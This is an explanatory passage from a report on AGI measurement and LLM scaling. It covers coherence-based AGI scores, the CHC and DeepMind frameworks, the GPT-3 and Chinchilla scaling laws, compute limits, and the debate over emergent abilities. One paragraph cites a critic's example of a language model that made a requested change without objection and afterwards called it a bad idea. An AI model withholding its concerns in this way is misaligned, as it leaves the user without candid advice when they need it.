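If the first system's zero rose to 1, its geometric mean would jump to about 20, while its arithmetic mean would barely change.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a score that covers a range of attitudes to weakness. It uses the generalised mean, where each s is a domain score as a fraction of full marks and n is the number of domains:

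$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati takes the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1. For GPT-5, using the original 58% profile, the values at p = 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 are 58%, 50%, 16%, 0% and 0%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average of 23.75%, in line with the published score of 24%. GPT-4 scores 7%.

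GPT-5's profile contains a zero, so its geometric mean should be zero. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth of the maximum score to keep the formula from breaking down. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved the geometric mean but changed the overall score of 24% much less.

The measure's sensitivity to the lowest score is a bigger problem. Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, at 61%, but its coherence score is about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. That might be fair if poor memory limits every other ability. But the result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for the domain fell from 70% to 19%, almost entirely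 because of its zero on the card-sorting test. Finer divisions tend to produce more zeros, and so lower scores, without any change in the model.

In support of the 24%, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. This agreement is weak evidence. GPT-5.5 later scored 85% on those puzzles, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Under Fourati's formula, a system with no long-term memory storage could score only about 38%, even with full marks everywhere else. If GPT-5.5 still lacked that storage, its scores on the two measures would be at least 47 points apart.

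### Human factors and machine abilities

CHC theory comes from comparisons between people, which allow a short test to stand for a much broader ability. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards will probably do well on other tasks that need working memory, but a machine trained in a completely different way might do well on the test and badly on the other tasks. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would suggest a serious impairment in a person.

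Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict how people do on other cognitive tests, but this need not hold for AI, they say, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other domain. They also cite research showing that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in pretraining. But more computation could improve many skills at once even if those skills share nothing like g. The ten domains therefore work better as a checklist of what educated adults can do than as a description of an AI system's components. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the domains as components, though, when they compare them to the parts of an engine that is limited by its weakest part.

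The ten domains also have no direct test of whether a system will raise concerns about a request unprompted. In *A bad definition of AGI*, a critic describes asking a language model to make a change, which it did without objecting. When the critic then asked whether the change had been a good idea, the model was firmly against it. The critic compares it to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the haircut they ask for and then tells them they look awful. Aguilera Briones makes a related criticism, that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

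The equal weights reflect ignorance about how much each domain should count, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability, because the body is important in human cognition. A system with perfect scores in the paper's four cognitive areas but no ability to sense or move would get 50%. Equal weights are defensible for an overview, but the choice of weights can easily change a total by more than the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The domain scores are more informative because they don't depend on the weights.

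### DeepMind's profiles without a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out a Google DeepMind framework that has no overall score. The group includes Shane Legg, who co-wrote the universal intelligence formula. They argue that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems with people rigorously enough.

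Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They recommend measuring speed separately, not as a faculty. Evaluators would give an AI system private tests that it could not have seen in training, and give the same tests to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people that the system outperformed. A result below the median on any faculty would count as a significant weakness, however good the others were.

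The two frameworks could reach opposite verdicts on the same product. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of how it stores information. If an assistant saved notes between sessions and consulted them reliably, they could credit it with memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would switch the tools off. Testing the whole system is a better guide to what a user will get, but testing without tools shows more clearly what the model itself lacks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history test with web access mostly measures the ability to search, and say that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

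Their paper plots only hypothetical systems, because good tests did not yet exist for much of the framework. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), DeepMind announced a $200,000 contest for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on 1 June 2026.

No 2026 model appears to have a published score on the older CHC-based scale either. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on those two models' published scores. GPT-6 Astra's success at research-level mathematics would not raise its total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Finding out how much closer Astra is to 100% would require testing it in the areas where GPT-5 lost points, starting with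 how much it remembers after two days.

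## GPT-3 and the scaling of next-word prediction

Most leading systems, including GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, start from the method behind GPT-3, which is next-token prediction with a single transformer. Developers have since used larger networks, more text and more computation. The approach relies on prediction improving steadily with scale, for which there is precise evidence, and on better prediction bringing broader competence, which is much harder to measure.

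### What it takes to predict a word

After the passage "Lena flew from Paris to the capital of Japan. It was raining when she landed in", the grammar makes a place name likely. A model that had learned only this would spread its probability over thousands of places, and if it gave "Tokyo" a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that word would be 6.9. A model that also gave more probability to names already in the passage would predict "Paris". To give "Tokyo" a high probability, a model has to encode that Tokyo is Japan's capital and infer that travellers land at their destination. At a probability of 95%, the loss falls to 0.05.

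Gradient descent therefore favours parameter changes that capture the grammar, the fact or the inference. But a low loss on one passage does not prove that the model made the inference, because the same sentence may have appeared many times in its training data.

### GPT-3's results

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens to see how size affected performance. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

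OpenAI then tested the models without training them on any of the test tasks. In one test, LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires using the whole passage. The previous record was 68%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. Without examples, nothing indicates that the passage must end after one word, so a model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples made the task clear. The same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so the ability to learn from them seems to have come with size.

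GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without searching any documents. A system trained for such questions, which could search 21 million documents, scored 68%. GPT-3 did worse on Natural Questions, which covers finer details, scoring 29.9% against 36.6% for a much smaller model trained specifically for the task. It also had difficulty judging whether one statement followed from another.

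Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had doubled the size of a model and gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and some concluded that much larger hardware and datasets were not the way forward. GPT-3 was strong evidence against that view, though part of its gain came from the examples in the prompt. A bug in OpenAI's filter left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and retraining the model to fix this would have cost too much. OpenAI's own analysis found the leaked questions made little difference to most scores.

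### The first scaling laws

OpenAI had grounds to expect that a larger model would predict better. A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computation, provided that nothing else was holding the model back. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly mattered. With plenty of data, the loss for a model with N parameters was:

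$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2 to the power of −0.076 is about 0.95. The exponent for computation was smaller, at 0.050. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. GPT-3 extended this trend by two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

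Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. Their results favoured large models. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly this. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters, but DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

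### Gopher against Chinchilla

A DeepMind team soon concluded that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

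They blamed part of the disagreement on the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent, which developers usually reduce over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models. Halfway through a long schedule, while the steps are still large, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. Most of the earlier models were also very small.

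Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people could reasonably continue most sentences in several ways. The other two terms are the penalties for having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of text. To test the formula, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text:

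| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

Gopher loses far more from its shortage of training text than it gains from its size. Tests of the two models supported this. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed much less computation to run.

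The constants in the formula turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and fitted the formula again:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

They found two causes of the error. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The Hoffmann team's fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as the team confirmed. With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but by about half as much as under the original constants.

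The correction also brought the formula into line with the team's other two methods. The original formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other methods supported the 20 that the team used. The corrected formula also gives about 20. That ratio became a common rule of thumb, but it only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A company that expects to serve many users may do better with a smaller model trained on far more text, because each answer will then cost less.

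The most important change for anyone planning larger models is that the unavoidable loss rises from 1.69 to about 1.82. Further scaling could therefore lower Chinchilla's loss by at most 0.16, rather than 0.25. Under the corrected formula, each tenfold increase in computation, divided in the best way, removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Ten times Chinchilla's computation would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, and a hundred times would lower it to 1.89.

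### What the loss leaves out

The original formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss will be 0.06 lower than Gopher's, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 13.6% to 14.4%. Nobody could have worked out from this that Chinchilla would gain 12 points on MMLU's professional law questions but lose 5 on college mathematics, though the 5-point loss may be due to chance.

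A scaling law cannot show which abilities a model has learned, because the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on multi-step arithmetic, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model has learned to do arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005, and slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower it by the same amount.

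Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that performance on some tasks jumps at a certain scale while the loss falls smoothly. On other tasks, performance gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably.

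Loss is a better guide to ability when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that such models have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size or design. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. The comparison is unreliable if the training data differ, and Berti and colleagues warn that the link between loss and ability can also fail on material unlike the training data.

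### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers want scaling laws mainly to test ideas on cheap models before paying for an expensive one. Many researchers had come to doubt that very small models were useful for this, because their results often failed to hold for larger models. Lourie and colleagues traced much of the problem to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the laws' predictions on models with up to 268 million.

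With only 4 combinations of settings tried at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because few combinations suit them. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million. The search is still practical because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

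The laws worked for models up to about ten times larger than those used to fit them, but were much less reliable beyond that. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs at the same sizes gave increasingly different predictions, because their estimates of the unavoidable loss differed. Small models' losses are so far above that level that they barely constrain the estimate. In the Chinchilla formula, this estimate changed from 1.69 to 1.82 for a different reason, but it also matters most at large scales.

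One of their experiments shows how this can affect a practical decision. Transformers include normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, and designers can put these steps before or after the other operations in a layer. Putting them before worked better at every size where the fitted laws were most reliable. If each design had its own unavoidable loss, the curves predicted that putting them after would eventually work better, at sizes nobody had tested. If both designs had the same unavoidable loss, the curves predicted that it never would. Small experiments were therefore good evidence about which design to try next, but they couldn't reliably predict the loss of a model thousands of times larger. The largest model in the study had less than a six-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

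### Limits on text, chips, power and money

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth is split equally between parameters and text, the amount of training text must more than double every year. The amount people write each year doesn't grow that fast. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, over 500 times as many as GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl dataset contained.

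Developers can train on the same text more than once, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not test how repeating data changes their law. Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. This works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists risks including model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the rarer patterns of human writing.

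The supply of chips is a more immediate limit. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the analyst Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, but it needed many of them to answer users' questions and run experiments. Scaling up GPT-4's pretraining a hundredfold would have taken about 800,000 chips for months. OpenAI could in principle get more chips, since Epoch AI estimates that it used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If runs can't keep getting longer, Epoch AI expects that this growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

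If each chip draws about a kilowatt of electricity, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts throughout a training run, not counting cooling. Lourie and colleagues note that the experiments leading up to the final training run now account for most of the cost of developing a model.

A design called mixture-of-experts makes a model larger without a matching rise in computation. It replaces the single feed-forward network in each layer of a transformer with many networks, called experts, and adds a small router that scores them and sends each token to only a few. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for any one token, so training it would take about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 50 billion, though the hardware would still have to hold all trillion in memory. Google's Switch Transformer had already reached 1.7 trillion parameters when Chinchilla appeared.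 An early study found that adding experts helped less as models got larger, but Hoffmann and colleagues thought it might have underestimated the benefit because it kept the amount of training text fixed.

Better training methods can also achieve the same result with less computation. The start-up Magic announced in September 2026 that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model with freely available parameters, using about a fiftieth of the computation. The run cost about $0.5 million, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). A version trained with ten times as much computation predicted held-out code, research papers and mathematics better than any competing open model that Magic tested. The reduction in computation needed to reach a given loss is impressive, but it is less certain how much of this gain carries over to abilities, because Magic and DeepSeek trained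 on different data.

Developers can also let a model work through a problem at length before answering. This can improve its answers without a larger model, but each question then takes more computation.

### Pretraining in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, by the 6ND formula. The original GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2026 the largest training run with a published estimate was xAI's Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's. That total includes any reinforcement learning, so Grok 4's pretraining may have used considerably less compute.

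In between, many people came to believe that pretraining no longer brought worthwhile gains. Much of the evidence concerned a large OpenAI model known internally as Orion and released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), a Chinese news report based largely on leaks, describes Orion as a disappointment that OpenAI downgraded. It adds that OpenAI completed no full-scale pretraining of a new frontier model for more than two years after GPT-4o in May 2024, and improved its models mainly through later training and longer reasoning. That overstates the gap, since GPT-4.5 was a large new pretrained model, but OpenAI's emphasis did shift.

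A model could be disappointing even if the scaling laws held exactly. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only a few hundredths at this scale, and each further tenfold increase lowers it by less. Chips were also scarce, and reinforcement learning offered quicker gains on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Pretraining could therefore have become a worse investment than the alternatives.

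OpenAI then returned to larger runs. GPT-6 Astra was its largest training project so far, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. Training compute depends on the speed of the chips and how long they ran, as well as how many were used.

According to leaks reported by 凤凰网, Astra has 10 trillion parameters. By Hoffmann and colleagues' projection, training an ordinary transformer of that size with the best use of compute would take about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, 26 times as many as Grok 4. If the leaks are right, Astra is more likely to be a mixture-of-experts model, or to have been trained on far less text per parameter than the rule of thumb recommends.

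Astra's success suggests that larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile, but it does not show how much they contribute. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and has not published a comparison that changes only one of them.

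## Three-digit addition and the dispute over sudden abilities

Scaling laws let OpenAI predict fairly well the loss that a larger GPT-3 would reach, but not whether it could add. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. The paper compares the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on one day, which is much harder to predict.

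People make two claims about jumps like this. One is that the ability appears suddenly, over a narrow range of model sizes. The other is that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Either can be true without the other. Water freezes suddenly but at a known temperature, and a slow improvement can be a surprise if it follows a long period without change.

### A list of abilities that appeared with size

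From published results, Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of abilities that met their definition of emergence. They took families of models that differed mainly in scale and plotted each family's test scores against training compute. An ability went on the list if scores stayed near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it. These are a few of the entries, with the scale at which each ability appeared:

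| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often repeat falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

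The list also includes techniques that only help large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved results on mathematical word problems only in models with at least about 68 billion parameters.

People can badly misjudge why a model fails, as the test of word senses shows. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and OpenAI suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute.

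But the scale at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed 68 billion parameters to make progress on an arithmetic test where GPT-3 needed 13 billion. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where neither GPT-3 nor a version of LaMDA twice PaLM's size had done so. More recently, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, solved every problem in a set of simple additions without special training in arithmetic. The number of parameters alone therefore cannot explain the jumps.

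### The argument from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If p is the probability that a model gets any one token right, and the answer has L tokens, then:

$$p = e^{-\text{loss}} \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} \qquad \text{wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

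Suppose that the answer to a three-digit addition has four digits, each of them a token:

| Parameters | Reported accuracy | Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all four right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | under 1% | 0.32 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 0.53 | 8% | 1.9 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.95 | 81% | 0.2 |

The chance of getting one digit right rises only threefold, but the chance of getting all four right rises eightyfold. Someone who counted wrong digits would have seen the 13-billion-parameter model making clear progress, even though it almost never got a whole sum right.

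The calculation assumes that an error in one digit makes an error in the next no more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, and that a model's error rate also varies from token to token. This can make a large difference. If GPT-3 got each digit right 95% of the time, it should have managed about 77% of four-digit additions, which have answers of up to five digits, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports about 25%. GPT-3 seems to get individual digits wrong more often in longer sums, perhaps because they involve more carrying. The figures of 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95 are also just the ones that reproduce the reported accuracies, so they show only that steady improvement could have produced the jump.

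A short test or a gap between model sizes can also make a rise look steeper. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will get about one sum in 625 right, so it has an 85% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its results cannot show how steep the rise from 8% to 80% was.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models gave to the correct answer was already rising while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, which do not require a model to get a string of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 49%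 to 51% goes from no marks to full marks.

### Changing the measure

In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four models from the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell steadily. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. This is good evidence that small models had some ability to do the task. It is weaker evidence that ability improves smoothly with size, because the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest and a jump could have occurred anywhere in between.

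"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests and the source of many of the claimed jumps in ability. Over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice marking. Both measures are very common, so that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used them. A more direct check rescored LaMDA's published answers to multiple-choice tests, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gave to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

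Finally, they produced sudden jumps in ability in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but when they counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they were given credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

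The image experiments prove that a measure alone can create a jump, but not that this happened in every language test. The paper claims only that some reported abilities were mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying there was no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One difficulty is that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing measure is often the one users care about. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of Stanford slides about the paper, questions whether the abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probabilities of single tokens. According to the slides, sudden transitions are also common in mathematics.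 For example, if links form at random between members of a network, groups whose members are all linked to each other go from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present over a narrow range of link probabilities.

### A threshold in the loss

According to the scoring argument, a jump should disappear under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found two tests where the jump remained. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

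On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were the MMLU exam questions, a similar Chinese collection (C-Eval), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The threshold remained when the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score.

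The Brier score improved slightly before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this was not progress. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that guesses confidently gets a worse score, which it can improve just by becoming less confident. The models never did better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. This also weakens the LaMDA result, because a smooth fall in the Brier score indicates gradual learning only once the model beats an even guess.

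A threshold in the loss would explain why the model size at which an ability appears keeps changing. Suppose an ability required a loss of 2.0 on Chinchilla's training data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 270 billion parameters to reach it, but a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need only about 30 billion. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if only models with a loss below some threshold have it.

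Their threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own data and way of dividing text into tokens, and they did not try continuous measures on the mathematical problems. Scores begin to improve at the threshold and then rise gradually, so a graph of the results bends where Wei and colleagues' graphs seem to jump. The change is less sudden, but extrapolating from the flat part of the graph would still fail to predict it.

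### One ability behind many

Most of the tests on Wei and colleagues' list put instructions or worked examples in the model's input. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* treats this as another major ground for criticism, because the models may owe their success to in-context learning. Lu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues discuss, attribute many of the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning.

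GPT-3's arithmetic results give the idea some support. The full model got 4% of four-digit additions right with no examples, 14% with one and about 25% with several. A few examples are very unlikely to have taught it to add, but they may have helped it use what it had learned in training. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued a model's training in a new language. When the switch was abrupt, in-context learning was almost completely lost within 2,000 training steps. The model still learned to predict the new language, but the expected abilities did not appear.

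If Lu and colleagues are right, dozens of surprising abilities may all be in-context learning, which would make the list much less alarming. But this would not settle whether in-context learning itself appears suddenly, and Berti and colleagues note that it does not have to improve abruptly. It also cannot account for everything GPT-3 could do, because the model had some success without being given examples.

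### Chance in training

Graphs of ability against size usually show one model at each size, but training involves chance. A number called the seed determines the parameters' random starting values and the random order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit additions, using 200 seeds at each size.

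At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seeds fell into two groups. Some had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the others had failed almost completely. As the models got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance, respectively, of learning three-digit addition. If a laboratory trained hundreds of models at each size, the average success rate would rise in even steps. If it trained only one at each size, it would see individual failures and successes, quite possibly with a single leap between them. Another laboratory doing the same could see the leap at a different size.

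The models still fell into two groups when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring method alone did not produce the split. There was also a real threshold, since no models succeeded until the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

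Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so for MMLU the team started from the existing Qwen2.5 models and randomised only the last part of the network. They did this 80 times for each setting, each time continuing the training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the models with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better.

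Much of this split therefore reflected skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of history or law. Learning the format might also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval, but not the one on word problems, which aren't multiple-choice. The two studies fit together less well on how loss relates to ability. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the training losses formed a single cluster while the MMLU results formed two, so models with similar losses did not always have similar abilities. Nobody has shown whether the largest models vary this much, because developers rarely train the same model more than once.

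### How to forecast a jump

If a jump in addition accuracy comes from all-or-nothing marking, a forecaster can measure how often small models get each digit right, fit a curve for that task, extend it to larger models, and work out the chance of a completely correct answer. Marking thousands of sums also helps, because it can distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. Once models have begun to succeed at a task, forecasters can use their results to predict how much larger models will perform. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

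The harder case is a task on which every existing model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from such models. Finetuning means training a model further on examples of one task, and it makes the ability appear in weaker models. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They described a model's score on a task with a flat line that starts to rise at some loss E:

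$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is the slope of the rise. D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To forecast when the ability would appear without finetuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

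The team fitted these curves to a 3-billion-parameter model saved at many points during training, then checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could forecast the start of improvement using about a quarter of the compute at which it occurred. On the other two tests, which cover common sense and grammar, they needed about half.

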